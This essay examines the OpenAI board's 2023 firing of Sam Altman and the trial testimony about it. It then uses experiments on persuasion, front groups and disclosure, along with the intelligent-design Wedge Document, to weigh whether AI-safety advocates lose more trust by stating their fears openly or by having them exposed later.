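Altman agreed to an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale as part of the deal for his return. In March 2024, the firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI's summary added that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because it was concerned about product safety or the pace of development. This is useful evidence because OpenAI, with Altman back in charge, had little reason to protect the old board from accusations of zealotry. But no written report came out, so the public had only the summary, and OpenAI had picked two of the new directors after close conversations with Altman. Shivon Zilis, a former director who is close to Elon Musk, testified that she was most worried by the investigators' failure to tell the public what had really happened, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

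Toner gave her first detailed public account in May 2024. She said Altman hadn't told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund or that the company was about to release ChatGPT, and that he had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She also said two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and supplied screenshots of what they considered lying and manipulation.

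Much of the rest came out through Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission. Sutskever answered lawyers' questions on 1 October 2025 and testified at the trial in May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. Keach Hagey, who published a biography of Altman in 2025, had written that Sutskever was waiting until the board's makeup allowed it. Sutskever confirmed this under oath, saying he had needed a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam". The independent directors, most likely through D'Angelo, then asked him for evidence. His 52-page memo began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

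Sutskever fits poorly into the theory of an effective-altruist plot. He thought Toner's paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and had at one point supported removing her from the board. He was also "very unhappy" about the proposed merger with Anthropic. Most of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who testified that her own concerns were "completely management related". Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reported that remark and a list of complaints Murati had written as early as September 2022, including constant changes of priority and Altman's habit of taking concerns about her work to other people.

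Toner's paper played a part in the firing. According to testimony that Field and Lopatto summarized, Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign over it. That director denied saying so. The directors could treat this as another case of Altman misleading them, though a skeptic could also think Toner was protecting her seat on the board.

The merger talks with Anthropic are harder to dismiss as grounds for suspicion. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much more supportive of a merger than he was, Toner most of all, though he didn't know whether she or Anthropic had approached the other first. Toner testified that a merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The talks began after the firing, when OpenAI seemed close to collapse, and ended quickly. They show that Toner would have trusted Anthropic's leaders to run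 OpenAI, but not that she removed Altman to put them in charge.

Altman told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Sutskever's memo against him had weaknesses, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati's word and didn't check her stories with the other people involved. He said afterward that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026, but only because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman lied. Even if the directors were wrong about him, they may still have fired him because they thought he was dishonest.

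### Complaints about honesty and fears about AI

Fortune (2026) quoted Toner's sworn explanation that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. Most of the specific complaints would have worried directors even at a company that had nothing to do with AI.

| Complaint | Who made it | Would it matter at an ordinary company? |
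|---|---|---|
| Altman didn't tell the board that he owned the startup fund | Toner | Yes |
| He told different people opposite things and set executives against each other | Murati, Sutskever | Yes |
| He released ChatGPT without telling the board | Toner, Zilis | Yes, for a major product |
| He falsely said lawyers had cleared a model to skip safety review | Murati | Yes, and more so if the model could be dangerous |
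| He shouldn't have "his finger on the button" | Sutskever | No |

Murati testified that her main worry was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). That objection didn't depend on a theory about superintelligence.

The complaint about safety review concerns both management and safety. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had agreed that a new model could bypass the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Lying about legal advice is a management problem at any company, and it is more serious if the lie could lead to the release of a dangerous model.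 Sutskever's memo seems to cover the same episode, but he admitted under questioning that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

Fear of AI probably made the directors less willing to tolerate an executive they distrusted. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she also said the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". During the negotiations over Altman's return, Murati texted him that the directors didn't want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence).

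The board would probably have kept an honest chief executive who released the same products at the same speed. Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch whom the directors hired as a temporary replacement, said he wouldn't have taken the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models". He had reason to reassure a staff that was about to leave, but OpenAI's summary of the inquiry supports the same conclusion. A furniture company's board, however, might have given a dishonest chief executive a warning and another year. If these guesses are right, concern about AI was part of the directors' motive, but they weren't trying to slow the technology down, so Armstrong's "decel" was the wrong word for them.

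### Whether the crisis was a turning point

People had begun to distrust safety advocates' motives before the firing. Marc Andreessen's essay came out in June 2023, Andrew Ng made his accusation in October, and Politico's main report appeared five weeks before the board acted. Roberts called the affair "another" black eye. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed a year earlier, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried, then the movement's most famous supporter, of fraud about two weeks before the firing. Anxiety about the movement was already part of the politics of OpenAI's board.

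The crisis added a new accusation. Politico had described people who influenced laws through advice and money. Armstrong said similar people had taken control of a company and nearly destroyed it. His story was short and involved famous people, and investors could understand it without knowing anything about Senate disclosure forms.

It is much harder to show that this changed what happened in Washington. The main attacks that followed had other visible causes and could have happened even if Altman had never been fired. The House Science Committee was asking about research grants, Politico's RAND story (which VentureBeat and Senator Cruz built on) concerned an executive order, and David Sacks was complaining about state laws. The crisis may have made editors and lawmakers more willing to pursue them, but that is a guess. Legislators also kept working on AI safety. California's legislature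 passed SB 1047 nine months after the firing, although Governor Newsom vetoed it.

Investors' reactions are better documented, but they don't show that anyone changed their mind. Hoffman and Armstrong commented during a week when a great deal of money was at risk, and Andreessen had already been hostile for five months. Showing a turning point would require finding investors or congressional staff who trusted safety advocates in October and stopped because of the firing. Failing that, a researcher could count hostile articles about effective altruism before and after 17 November and check how many cited OpenAI and how many cited Politico. Roberts's "safe bet" was a forecast, and later writers who call the crisis decisive need such evidence.

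The consequences were clearer inside OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for advanced AI, told the jury that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. The company was dissolving her team by the end of 2024, and she quit. She didn't show that Altman's firing caused this, and OpenAI might have made the same choices for commercial reasons. But three of the directors who had tried to hold Altman to account were gone within a week, which greatly weakened the case for relying on a nonprofit board to restrain an AI company.

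The affair also damaged the directors' reputation for competence. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced". A lawmaker could conclude that people worried about AI safety were poor managers without suspecting them of hiding anything. Explaining the directors' true motives would address suspicions of a hidden agenda, but not doubts about their competence.

Even the full testimony didn't persuade everyone to respect safety staff. Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, wrote that she was "having a hard time taking Rosie Campbell seriously" and called believers in artificial general intelligence "AI cultists". Lopatto had heard the directors' complaints about Altman's honesty at length. She objected to the beliefs about the technology that Campbell had stated openly in court.

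### How the board's silence let others name the motive

Field recalled that OpenAI's brief announcement on Friday immediately set off conspiracy theories on X. On Sunday the directors said that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had prevented them from supervising the company properly. This was somewhat clearer, but they still gave no example. Late that night, Shear wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", in a post that the newsletter writer Max Read quoted. This direct denial came more than two days after the announcement, from someone who had taken no part in the decision.

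Murati could have corrected the story sooner. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she publicly supported his return and was the first to sign the employees' letter. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with board members had contributed to the firing. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If employees had known that their own chief technology officer had brought complaints to the board, they would have found it harder to blame the philosophy of two outside directors.

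The directors seem to have stated their main reason truthfully in the first announcement, unlike an adviser who tells a senator about pathogens and leaves out extinction. But the announcement included no facts that would make a stranger believe it. People could easily look up the directors' affiliations but not the story of the startup fund, so they used the affiliations to explain the decision.

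More candor about extinction would not have helped the board. If Toner had announced on Friday night that AI might kill everyone, she would have seemed to confirm the story of a coup. She needed to tell people about the fund and the release of ChatGPT. The crisis is therefore weak evidence about whether advocates should disclose their fear of extinction early. But it is a warning to anyone with known ties to the movement who takes a drastic step and explains it badly, because opponents can attribute a motive to them based on their background and may be believed even when they are wrong.

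### Whether the directors could have said more

The directors had good reasons to follow legal advice and keep their first statement short. Altman might have sued if they had publicly called him a liar. Publishing Sutskever's memo would have identified executives who had spoken in confidence, and Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation. Sutskever had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He had also taken much of it from Murati without checking it, so a careful lawyer would not have wanted it published.

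These reasons justify the board's caution on Friday better than its caution over the next four days. Toner knew first-hand that the board hadn't heard about ChatGPT in advance, because she had learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. She could have told that story without exposing a witness, and did so six months later. The directors could also have immediately denied trying to slow AI development, which would have carried little legal risk if the denial was true.

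The directors could also have prepared better. Field and Lopatto reported that the board hadn't heard Altman's or Brockman's side, obtained their personnel files or consulted Microsoft. Murati, who wanted Altman back, testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". The directors could defend part of this, since Sutskever believed that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear". They may have needed secrecy to hold a vote at all, but that didn't require them to stay vague after Altman was gone.

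Even a fuller explanation might not have kept Altman out. Employees stood to lose millions of dollars if Thrive's deal failed, Microsoft was offering them jobs, and Murati thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Many would probably have signed the letter even after reading about the startup fund. But with a fuller explanation, reporters looking for a motive that weekend could have written about Altman's conduct as well as Toner's old employer.

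## What experiments show about hidden, exposed and disclosed motives

An adviser who fears extinction from AI has to decide whether to tell a senator. If she does, she loses an amount of trust C. If she leaves the fear out, she loses trust only if somebody exposes it, and then she loses E. If the chance of exposure is p, her average loss from leaving it out is pE. She therefore loses less trust on average with moderated framing than with candor when p is below C/E.

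Suppose the senator's trust in her runs from 0 to 100, and candor would lower it by 10 points and exposure by 25. If the chance that a reporter finds her old blog posts is below 10/25, or 0.4, she keeps more trust on average by talking only about pathogens. Above that, she does better to speak up at the first meeting.

Candid speakers can also face accusations, as Jack Clark of Anthropic did when David Sacks treated his openly stated fear as a lobbying tactic. If q is the chance of such an accusation and S is the trust lost to it, the adviser should now compare pE with C + qS. When q is 0.5 and S is 8, the expected loss from candor is 14 points and the break-even chance of exposure rises to 0.56. At an even chance of exposure, the expected loss from silence is 12.5 points, so she should now keep quiet, although the simpler formula favored speaking up. S should include only trust lost to accusations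 that a moderate speaker would have escaped. If Sacks would have attacked her either way, the loss appears on both sides and cancels out.

These numbers are invented to illustrate the method. Under the same formula, though, two people might sensibly choose differently. If a reporter has a 10% chance of finding the adviser out each year, the cumulative chance passes 0.4 in the fifth year and 0.56 in the eighth. A fellow who will leave Washington after one year therefore has much less to fear from exposure than a foundation that plans to stay for thirty.

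When the story comes out, the senator learns both what she believes and that she left it out. In the example, she would have lost 10 points for her belief anyway, so the omission accounts for the other 15. If he didn't mind the omission at all, E would equal C, the break-even chance would be 1, and silence could never lose her more trust than candor. The argument that candor protects trust therefore depends on how much people resent the hiding itself. She might even lose less trust for her belief if he learns of it late, after seeing that her advice is good.

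Experiments can estimate C and E, because researchers can randomly assign who hears about a motive at the start, who learns of it later and who never does. They can't measure how likely exposure is in Washington, which depends on reporters and political opponents. Estimates of q and S have to come mainly from what has happened to real advocates. The formula measures only trust, so it leaves out the value of a law that passed before anybody was exposed.

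### Why listeners discount a message

Persuasion knowledge is what people believe about a persuader's motives and tactics, which they use to discount the message. It includes beliefs about which tactics marketers use and how those tactics affect buyers psychologically (*Regulatory Focus and the Use of Persuasion Knowledge*). In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that theories of persuasion had ignored this knowledge, and described how consumers develop it and use it to revise their opinions of the product and the marketer.

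For example, a shopper starts to like a coat after a salesman praises it. Then she remembers that he works on commission, so she discounts the praise and perhaps thinks less of him, although she has learned nothing new about the coat. Similarly, the senator may first take a briefing on pathogens as an expert's judgment of what matters most. After he learns that his adviser fears extinction, he has another explanation for why she chose that subject, and he may discount the briefing even if every sentence in it was true.

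She can't use the model to decide whether to be candid. A senator who hears about extinction on the first day also knows her goal, and can start discounting what she says immediately. Similarly, researchers who study influencers' paid posts mostly assume that a label disclosing the payment makes viewers notice the attempt to persuade them and resist it. So the model gives reasons to expect both C and E to be above zero, but it can't be used to estimate how large they are.

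Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe a large literature that has spread from advertising into many other fields. Nielsen, Bellger and Siems recently applied theory from this literature to companies whose customers suspect them of "washing", or making themselves look more virtuous than they are. They argue that once this suspicion arises, the company's messages start to do harm instead of good, though they do not measure this reversal. If it also happened in AI policy, an exposed adviser would do better to stop giving briefings on pathogens altogether.

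### What exposure did to corporate front groups

A front group presents itself as independent while serving an undisclosed or obscured sponsor. In *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007) used three real front groups to test what happens when people believe such a group and then learn who is behind it. The National Wetlands Coalition, with Exxon-Mobil among its sponsors, opposed federal limits on developing wetlands. Citizens for Better Medicare, which Merck helped fund, opposed federal control of drug prices. Keep America Beautiful, which had Pepsi-Cola's support, opposed regulations meant to reduce litter.

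The participants were 204 students at three universities in the American Midwest, and each read about only one of the groups. In the first week they rated the issue, the group and the sponsor. In the third week they read a press release from the group, and in the fourth they read a news story that revealed the group's sponsor and real aims.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | At the start | After the press release | After the exposé |
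|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Credibility of the front group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the corporate sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

The press release made students slightly less supportive of government action and improved their opinion of the group. The exposé then more than reversed the group's gain, leaving its credibility 0.6 points lower than before the press release. The sponsor lost about half a point, even though the press release had not significantly raised its credibility. Similarly, a foundation could gain no credibility with a senator while its fellow was doing well, then lose some when a reporter named the foundation.

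The effect on opinions about the issue lasted better than the average suggests. In the second week, 116 of the students had read a general warning about groups that mislead the public, and their support for government action ended up slightly above where it began. Support among the other 88, who had received no warning, started at 5.51, fell to 5.13 after the press release and recovered only to 5.27 after the exposé, so more than half of the shift remained. Part of that shift may not have come from the campaign, because the researchers had picked students who favored government action, and people picked for a strong opinion often give a milder answer the next time. Still, it is quite possible for a campaign to lose its reputation and keep some of the support it won, which weakens the case for candor for an advocate who cares more about the bill than about her reputation.

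Pfau and colleagues measured how much credibility front groups lost when they were exposed, but not how much they would have lost by being open, because no student read a press release that named the sponsor from the start. The experiment is therefore consistent with advice either to disclose a sponsor or to hide it. The exposé lowered the groups' credibility by 0.97 points from the rating after the press release. If naming Exxon-Mobil openly would have lowered credibility by 0.4 points, hiding it would have lost less on average only if the chance of exposure was below about 0.41. If naming it would have lowered credibility by 0.8 points, that threshold rises to about 0.82, and a front group would usually have been the better choice.

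The loss is probably larger than an adviser would suffer for an omission. A student who admired the National Wetlands Coalition for protecting wetlands learned that it wanted to make them easier to develop, whereas a senator who backs a bill against engineered pathogens would still find that his adviser shares the bill's aim. On the other hand, the students read a single news story, while the fellows in Washington have faced hostile coverage for three years.

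### What happens when people expect persuasion

Disclosing a motive is partly a warning, because a senator who knows what an adviser wants can prepare to resist it. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the results of experiments in which researchers told people that someone was about to argue against their views. It reported the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers normally vary.

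In 17 studies that went on to deliver the argument, people who had been warned were 0.42 standard deviations less persuaded than people who hadn't, so the average warned person was less persuaded than about two-thirds of those who weren't warned. In six experiments, researchers varied how important the subject was to the listener, for example by telling students that an unwelcome university policy, such as new final examinations, would start either soon or years later. Across these experiments, a warning reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the subject was important to the listener and by almost nothing when it wasn't.

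The people who resisted seem to have done so by silently arguing back. In three studies, researchers gave people an unrelated task between the warning and the argument, and the warning had no significant effect. A senator's office has plenty of time to think of objections, and a senator from a state full of technology companies has good reason to. Opening with extinction risk could make him much harder to persuade.

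But a warning didn't make persuasion impossible. Seven studies also included people who received neither the warning nor the argument. People who received both moved 0.21 standard deviations further toward the speaker's position than people who received neither. The studies varied so much that, under a more cautious calculation, the true effect could be zero.

Wood and Quinn also found that people who were warned of an argument tended to move toward its position before hearing it, especially if they expected an expert. Wood and Quinn think they were protecting themselves from feeling gullible later. Most of the shift disappeared when researchers said that the argument was no longer coming. A senator who nods when an expert announces that she has come to talk about extinction may likewise drop his agreement after she leaves, so advocates who judge a meeting by how well it seemed to go may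 overestimate its effect.

These results show that C is probably above zero, but they don't show that silence is better. Discovering a hidden motive also warns the senator, and he will remember it at every later meeting, so the adviser who kept quiet may only have postponed the senator's resistance. The experiments also measured agreement with an argument, not trust in the person making it. And they used arguments against views that people already held, whereas many politicians have no settled view about whether AI companies should report dangerous capabilities.

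### Refusing to answer and being found out

John, Barasz and Norton (2016), in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, studied how people judge someone who openly declines to answer a question. In seven experiments, participants judged possible dates, job candidates and others who had either revealed something about themselves or chosen not to. Participants thought worse of the people who declined, mainly because those people seemed less trustworthy.

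In one experiment, participants acting as employers chose between two candidates. One had admitted to getting an F, and the other had not answered the question about grades. The silent candidate couldn't have done worse than an F, yet PBS reported that employers chose the one who admitted it 89% of the time. Most assumed that both had failed. According to the Harvard Gazette (2016), people still preferred those who confessed even after learning that the withheld information was less unpleasant. Silence even hurt people who were hiding something flattering, such as donating blood.

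The people who kept quiet didn't anticipate this. Many preferred to withhold unflattering facts about themselves, although observers would have thought better of them if they had revealed those facts. If advocates make the same mistake, they may overestimate how much candor would hurt them, or underestimate how bad it looks to dodge a question.

These experiments tested concealment rather than omission, which limits how far they apply to the senator's adviser. The employers could see that a question had been left blank, but a senator who has asked only about pathogens doesn't know that anything is missing. The results are good evidence that the adviser should answer if the senator asks what worries her most, but much weaker evidence about whether she should bring it up herself.

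Confession didn't increase trust in another experiment. *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* describes a study in which participants first decided whether to share money generously, then played a game in which a partner decided whether to trust them with more. In some versions, they could tell the partner how they had behaved earlier. Partners trusted the generous participants most. They trusted those who admitted being ungenerous no more than those who said nothing, and were especially wary of people who revealed that they had been ungenerous when they knew the trust game was coming.

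The difference may be partly because the employers were judging character, while the players were deciding what to do with their own money. A player who admits she was selfish gives her partner direct evidence about whether she will be selfish again. So the effect of an admission depends on what the listener can infer from it. If a senator thinks fear of extinction shows poor judgment, someone who admits to that fear may not earn enough respect for honesty to make up for it.

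*Distrusted disclosures* compares candor with exposure more directly. More than 350 participants judged someone who was either transgender or an atheist, and who had either revealed this deliberately or had it come out by accident. Average distrust was 2.60 after a deliberate disclosure and 3.35 after an accidental one. How the fact came out accounted for about 9% of the variation in distrust not explained by other factors in the analysis, a moderate effect.

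The penalty depended greatly on what was revealed. Distrust of transgender people rose from 3.04 to 4.12 when the disclosure was accidental, while the published averages for atheists imply a rise of only about a third of a point. These judgments reflect prejudice against people who had done nothing wrong, so they are evidence of how observers behave, not of what anyone owed them. They suggest that people resent an accidental discovery most when they already dislike what they discover. If the same is true in politics, a senator who despises effective altruism would be less likely to forgive an adviser for not mentioning a fear of extinction than a senator who merely finds that fear odd.

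Even convincing evidence that exposure hurts more than candor doesn't show whether hiding a motive was a bad gamble. To calculate the break-even chance from this comparison, we would also need to know how much participants distrusted someone about whom they had learned nothing. If that figure was 2.0, deliberate disclosure raised distrust by 0.6 points and accidental disclosure by 1.35, so the break-even chance was 0.44. If it was 2.4, the increases were 0.2 and 0.95, and the break-even chance was only 0.21.

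### Scientists who say openly what they want

Climate scientists have long worried that they will lose credibility if they call for particular policies. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a national sample of 1,235 Americans. Each participant read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. In some versions of the post, he only described recent evidence or discussed the risks and benefits of several policies. In others, he called for general action on climate change, lower emissions from coal plants, or more nuclear power plants.

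One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that Wilson was about as credible when he called for action, or for cuts at coal plants, as when he stuck to the evidence. Only his support for nuclear power made him less credible. Kotcher told The Scientist, in *The Science of Science Advocacy*, that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to engage in some forms of advocacy without losing credibility.

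This is the best evidence that C can be small. It fits the suggestion that an adviser can tell a senator she fears extinction without asking for a ban, since Wilson seems to have lost credibility for backing one unpopular policy and not for advocacy in general. But a general call for action on climate change was a familiar position in 2014, and a warning about extinction from AI may sound to many senators more like the call to build nuclear plants. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reported that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the experiment, warned that it was not "a green light" for scientists to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

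Participants also saw all of Wilson's posts as more scientific than political, and the researchers didn't test openly partisan ones. Conservatives gave him lower ratings whether or not he advocated anything, so keeping to the evidence helped him little with them. An adviser whom a senator already associates with the other party may similarly gain little from moderating her message.

Part of the reason may be that people assume an agenda anyway. According to *Controversy matters*, participants in an experiment on scientists' advocacy thought the scientist was trying to persuade them even when he only reported recent findings, and thought so more strongly when he recommended a solution. If a senator already suspects that a briefing on pathogens has some further purpose, the adviser suffers some of the harm that disclosing the purpose would cause, even without disclosing it.

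The kind of motive matters too. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 23% of American adults thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. It also cites research suggesting that people are more willing to let scientists influence policy if they seem to be acting in the public interest. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone can at least claim to be doing that. An undisclosed stake in an AI company is harder to present that way, so its exposure would probably do more damage.

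### How trust recovers after a lie

A senator who discovers his adviser's hidden motive can watch how she behaves in later meetings. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) reports an experiment on this kind of repeated interaction, in which 262 participants played a seven-round game for money. In each round, a player received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If the player passed it, the amount tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back.

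The researchers secretly controlled the partner. Every participant saw a partner who would return nothing in the first two rounds and a fair $9 in all the later ones. Half of the participants also received notes before the first two rounds in which the partner falsely promised to return $12, so the two groups differed only in whether they had been lied to.

Among participants who received no apology or new promise afterward, the lie changed the share willing to pass the money as follows, according to the researchers' statistical model.

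| Round | Effect of the earlier lie on the share who trusted |
|---|---|
| 2 | 35 percentage points higher |
| 3 | No difference |
| 4 | 15 points lower |
| 5 | 30 points lower |
| 6 | 36 points lower |
| Long-run estimate | 37 points lower |

The lie worked at first. Afterward, participants who had seen the partner act greedily but not lie gradually forgave him as he behaved well, while many of those he had lied to did not, so the gap between the groups grew. With only about 30 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

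Lying also made the partner's later promises much less effective. Before the third round, some participants received a note in which he promised to return $9 from then on. The promise raised the share who trusted him by 58 percentage points if he hadn't lied earlier, but by only about 7 if he had. An apology by itself did little even for partners who hadn't lied.

An adviser who leaves out her fear of extinction hasn't made the senator a false promise or taken his money. If he sees the omission as poor conduct but not a lie, the experiment suggests that a run of good advice could repair the damage. If she told him that pathogens were her only worry, good advice may not be enough, and he will have little reason to believe her when she promises to tell him everything in future. The effect of a lie grew over the rounds of the experiment, so the difference between omission and falsehood may matter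 much more to an adviser who works with the same committee for ten years than to one who gives a single briefing.

### From experiments to a senator's office

No published experiment seems to have compared an AI policy advocate who was open about being worried with one whose worry came out later. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines about AI measured people's worries, not their trust in whoever was warning them. Estimates for AI policy therefore have to rely on experiments on other subjects, in which students read about litter or strangers played games for a few dollars.

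Unlike these participants, congressional staff meet lobbyists every day and assume that each one wants something. Learning that an advocate has a further goal may therefore surprise them less than it surprised the students who had believed in the National Wetlands Coalition. For an ordinary lobbyist, both C and E are probably smaller in Washington than in an experiment. But a fellow works inside the office as its own expert, so her colleagues have less reason to be on guard with her than with a lobbyist and are likely to resent an exposure more.

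Exposure also affects people who had no say in the choice. Pfau's sponsors lost credibility along with their front groups, and an article about one fellow can hurt the rest. Suppose that if the adviser is exposed, she loses 25 points, as before, and 14 other fellows each lose 2 points with their own offices. The group then loses 53 points. If her candor would have lost her 10 points and hurt nobody else, candor is better for the group once the chance of exposure is above 19%, compared with 40% for her alone. At a 30% chance, keeping quiet would therefore be better for her but worse for the group. Candor could also hurt the other fellows, which would raise the group's threshold, since moderate advocates complain that clumsy candor makes offices suspicious of all of them.

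The formula counts every lost point of trust as equally bad, but a senator either keeps consulting the adviser or stops. Suppose he stops when his trust falls below 45. If his trust starts at 60, candor lowers it to 50 and she keeps her access, while exposure would lower it to 35 and end her access. If it starts at 50, candor lowers it to 40 and ends her access at once, while silence gives her a chance of keeping it. A trusted adviser therefore has more reason to speak up than a new one, even if both would lose the same number of points.

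This gives the new adviser a reason to begin with pathogens and raise extinction herself after a few months of useful work, before a reporter does. She would still be taking a risk by waiting, and the senator may ask why she did. But the distrust of accidental disclosures suggests that he would take it better from her than from a newspaper, and she could tell him while he still has time to change the bill.

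## The Wedge Document: how intelligent design's exposed strategy fared

The campaign for intelligent design offers some evidence of how exposure affects a movement over many years, which the front-group experiment couldn't provide because it ended in its fourth week. The campaign's private strategy leaked in 1999. Intelligent design is the claim that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than evolution does. The Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank, argued in public that this was a scientific question. In the leaked paper, it described intelligent design as a way to defeat materialism, the view that everything is matter and energy, and to restore belief in a world that God created.

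American law gave opponents of evolution a strong reason to argue in scientific terms. The Establishment Clause of the First Amendment forbids the government to establish a religion, and in 1968 the Supreme Court struck down an Arkansas law against teaching evolution. Opponents then asked schools to give equal time to the biblical account. When that failed in court, they promoted "creation science", which put similar beliefs into scientific language. In *Edwards* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled that states couldn't require schools to teach it. A federal district court in Pennsylvania found in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005) that intelligent design in its current form appeared after *Edwards*.

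### The plan and the Institute's reply

In 1999, someone gave a mail clerk in Seattle a packet to copy, marked "TOP SECRET" and "NOT FOR DISTRIBUTION", according to *A Crystal Anniversary for the Wedge Document* from the National Center for Science Education, a nonprofit that defends the teaching of evolution. The packet contained a fundraising proposal for a branch of the Discovery Institute then called the Center for the Renewal of Science and Culture. The text was soon on the internet, and the Institute later printed it in full in *The "Wedge Document"*, its reply to critics. The proposal compared materialist science to a giant tree, and the Institute's campaign to a small wedge that could split the trunk at its weakest points.

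| Phase | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Research, writing and publication | Pay fellows to do research and write books |
| Publicity and opinion-making | Win over journalists, academics, think tank leaders and congressional staff; hold seminars to help Christians defend their faith |
| Cultural confrontation and renewal | Challenge opponents at academic conferences; consider legal action if schools resisted; move into the social sciences and humanities |

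Within five years, the Institute wanted scientists to accept intelligent design as an alternative theory. It also wanted 30 books, 100 articles by its fellows, and ten states that included the theory in their science curricula. Within twenty years, it wanted intelligent design to be the dominant perspective in science and to "permeate our religious, cultural, moral and political life". The five-year objectives also included progress in opinion polls on sexuality, abortion and belief in God, which biologists would not normally expect a new theory to influence.

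The Institute ignored the fuss for several years, "content to enjoy the notoriety", and then answered its critics, "So What?" It said its aims had never been secret. Its first statement of purpose, posted on its website, included challenging materialism and its "destructive cultural legacies", and much of the disputed text had already appeared there or in a brochure. SourceWatch's *Center for Science and Culture* supports this and quotes an early version of the website, where the Institute announced that new science was "re-opening the case for the supernatural".

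The Institute also separated the basis of a theory from its implications, and wrote, "Motives don't matter in science. Evidence does." In its view, a scientist can infer a designer from the machinery of a cell and conclude that this supports belief in God, without having assumed God. The biologist Richard Dawkins had praised Darwin for making it possible to be an "intellectually fulfilled atheist", and nobody thinks this refutes Darwin.

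That is correct about whether an argument is sound, but it is less helpful to someone who can't judge the argument and has to decide whom to trust, such as a parent or a school board member. For that person, it matters that the Institute had set a deadline for research to succeed and had listed the moral changes it hoped would follow. The claim of openness is also only partly convincing, since a brochure for supporters doesn't inform a parent who has heard only about gaps in Darwin's theory. The Institute later dropped "Renewal" from the branch's name. The National Center for Science Education, an opponent, says it did so to escape the religious reference.

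### Six years in which the leak did little visible harm

The Institute remained in public life after the leak. About two years later, its publicist was celebrating front-page stories in The New York Times and the Los Angeles Times, according to Seattle Weekly's *The New Creationists*. Regular press coverage had been one of the document's objectives.

Opponents made more use of the leak. Barbara Forrest, a philosopher at Southeastern Louisiana University, wrote *Creationism's Trojan Horse* with the biologist Paul Gross, and Religion News Service's *Discovery Institute's 'Wedge' Document Described 20-Year Strategy* (2005) called the document a basis for the book. The leak gave a few determined critics material to study, and it did the most damage when one of them used the document in court.

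An associate of the Institute was certain, in *20 Years Ago, the Intelligent Design Movement's "Wedge Document" Was Exposed*, that the controversy would have happened even if nobody had written the document. This is probably right about the scientific dispute, because biologists had their own objections to intelligent design. It is harder to say whether critics would have drawn attention to the Institute's religious aims so persistently without a text to quote.

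### The Dover trial

In October 2004, the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, voted 6–3 to tell students about "gaps/problems in Darwin's theory" and about intelligent design. Teachers were to read ninth graders a statement that evolution was "not a fact" and that the book *Of Pandas and People* was available to anyone interested in intelligent design. The science teachers refused, so administrators read the statement instead. Eleven parents sued, and Judge John E. Jones III heard the case in autumn 2005.

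Under the tests courts then used, the policy was unconstitutional if its purpose was religious, if its main effect was to promote religion, or if an informed observer would see it as endorsing religion. The parents' lawyers had different evidence for different parts of these tests.

| Evidence | What it helped to show | Connection to the Dover policy |
|---|---|---|
| The board members' statements | Why the board adopted the policy | The board wrote the policy |
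| The drafts of *Pandas* | That intelligent design was creationism under a new name | The policy sent students to the book |
| The Wedge Document | That the movement's leaders had religious goals | The board said its members didn't know the document |

Board members' own statements settled the question of purpose. At a 2002 retreat, Alan Bonsell, later the board's president, named creationism as his top issue. In June 2004 William Buckingham, who chaired the curriculum committee, told a public meeting that someone had died on a cross 2,000 years ago and asked whether someone could take a stand for him. That August the board's lawyer warned that a policy adopted for religious reasons would be hard to defend.

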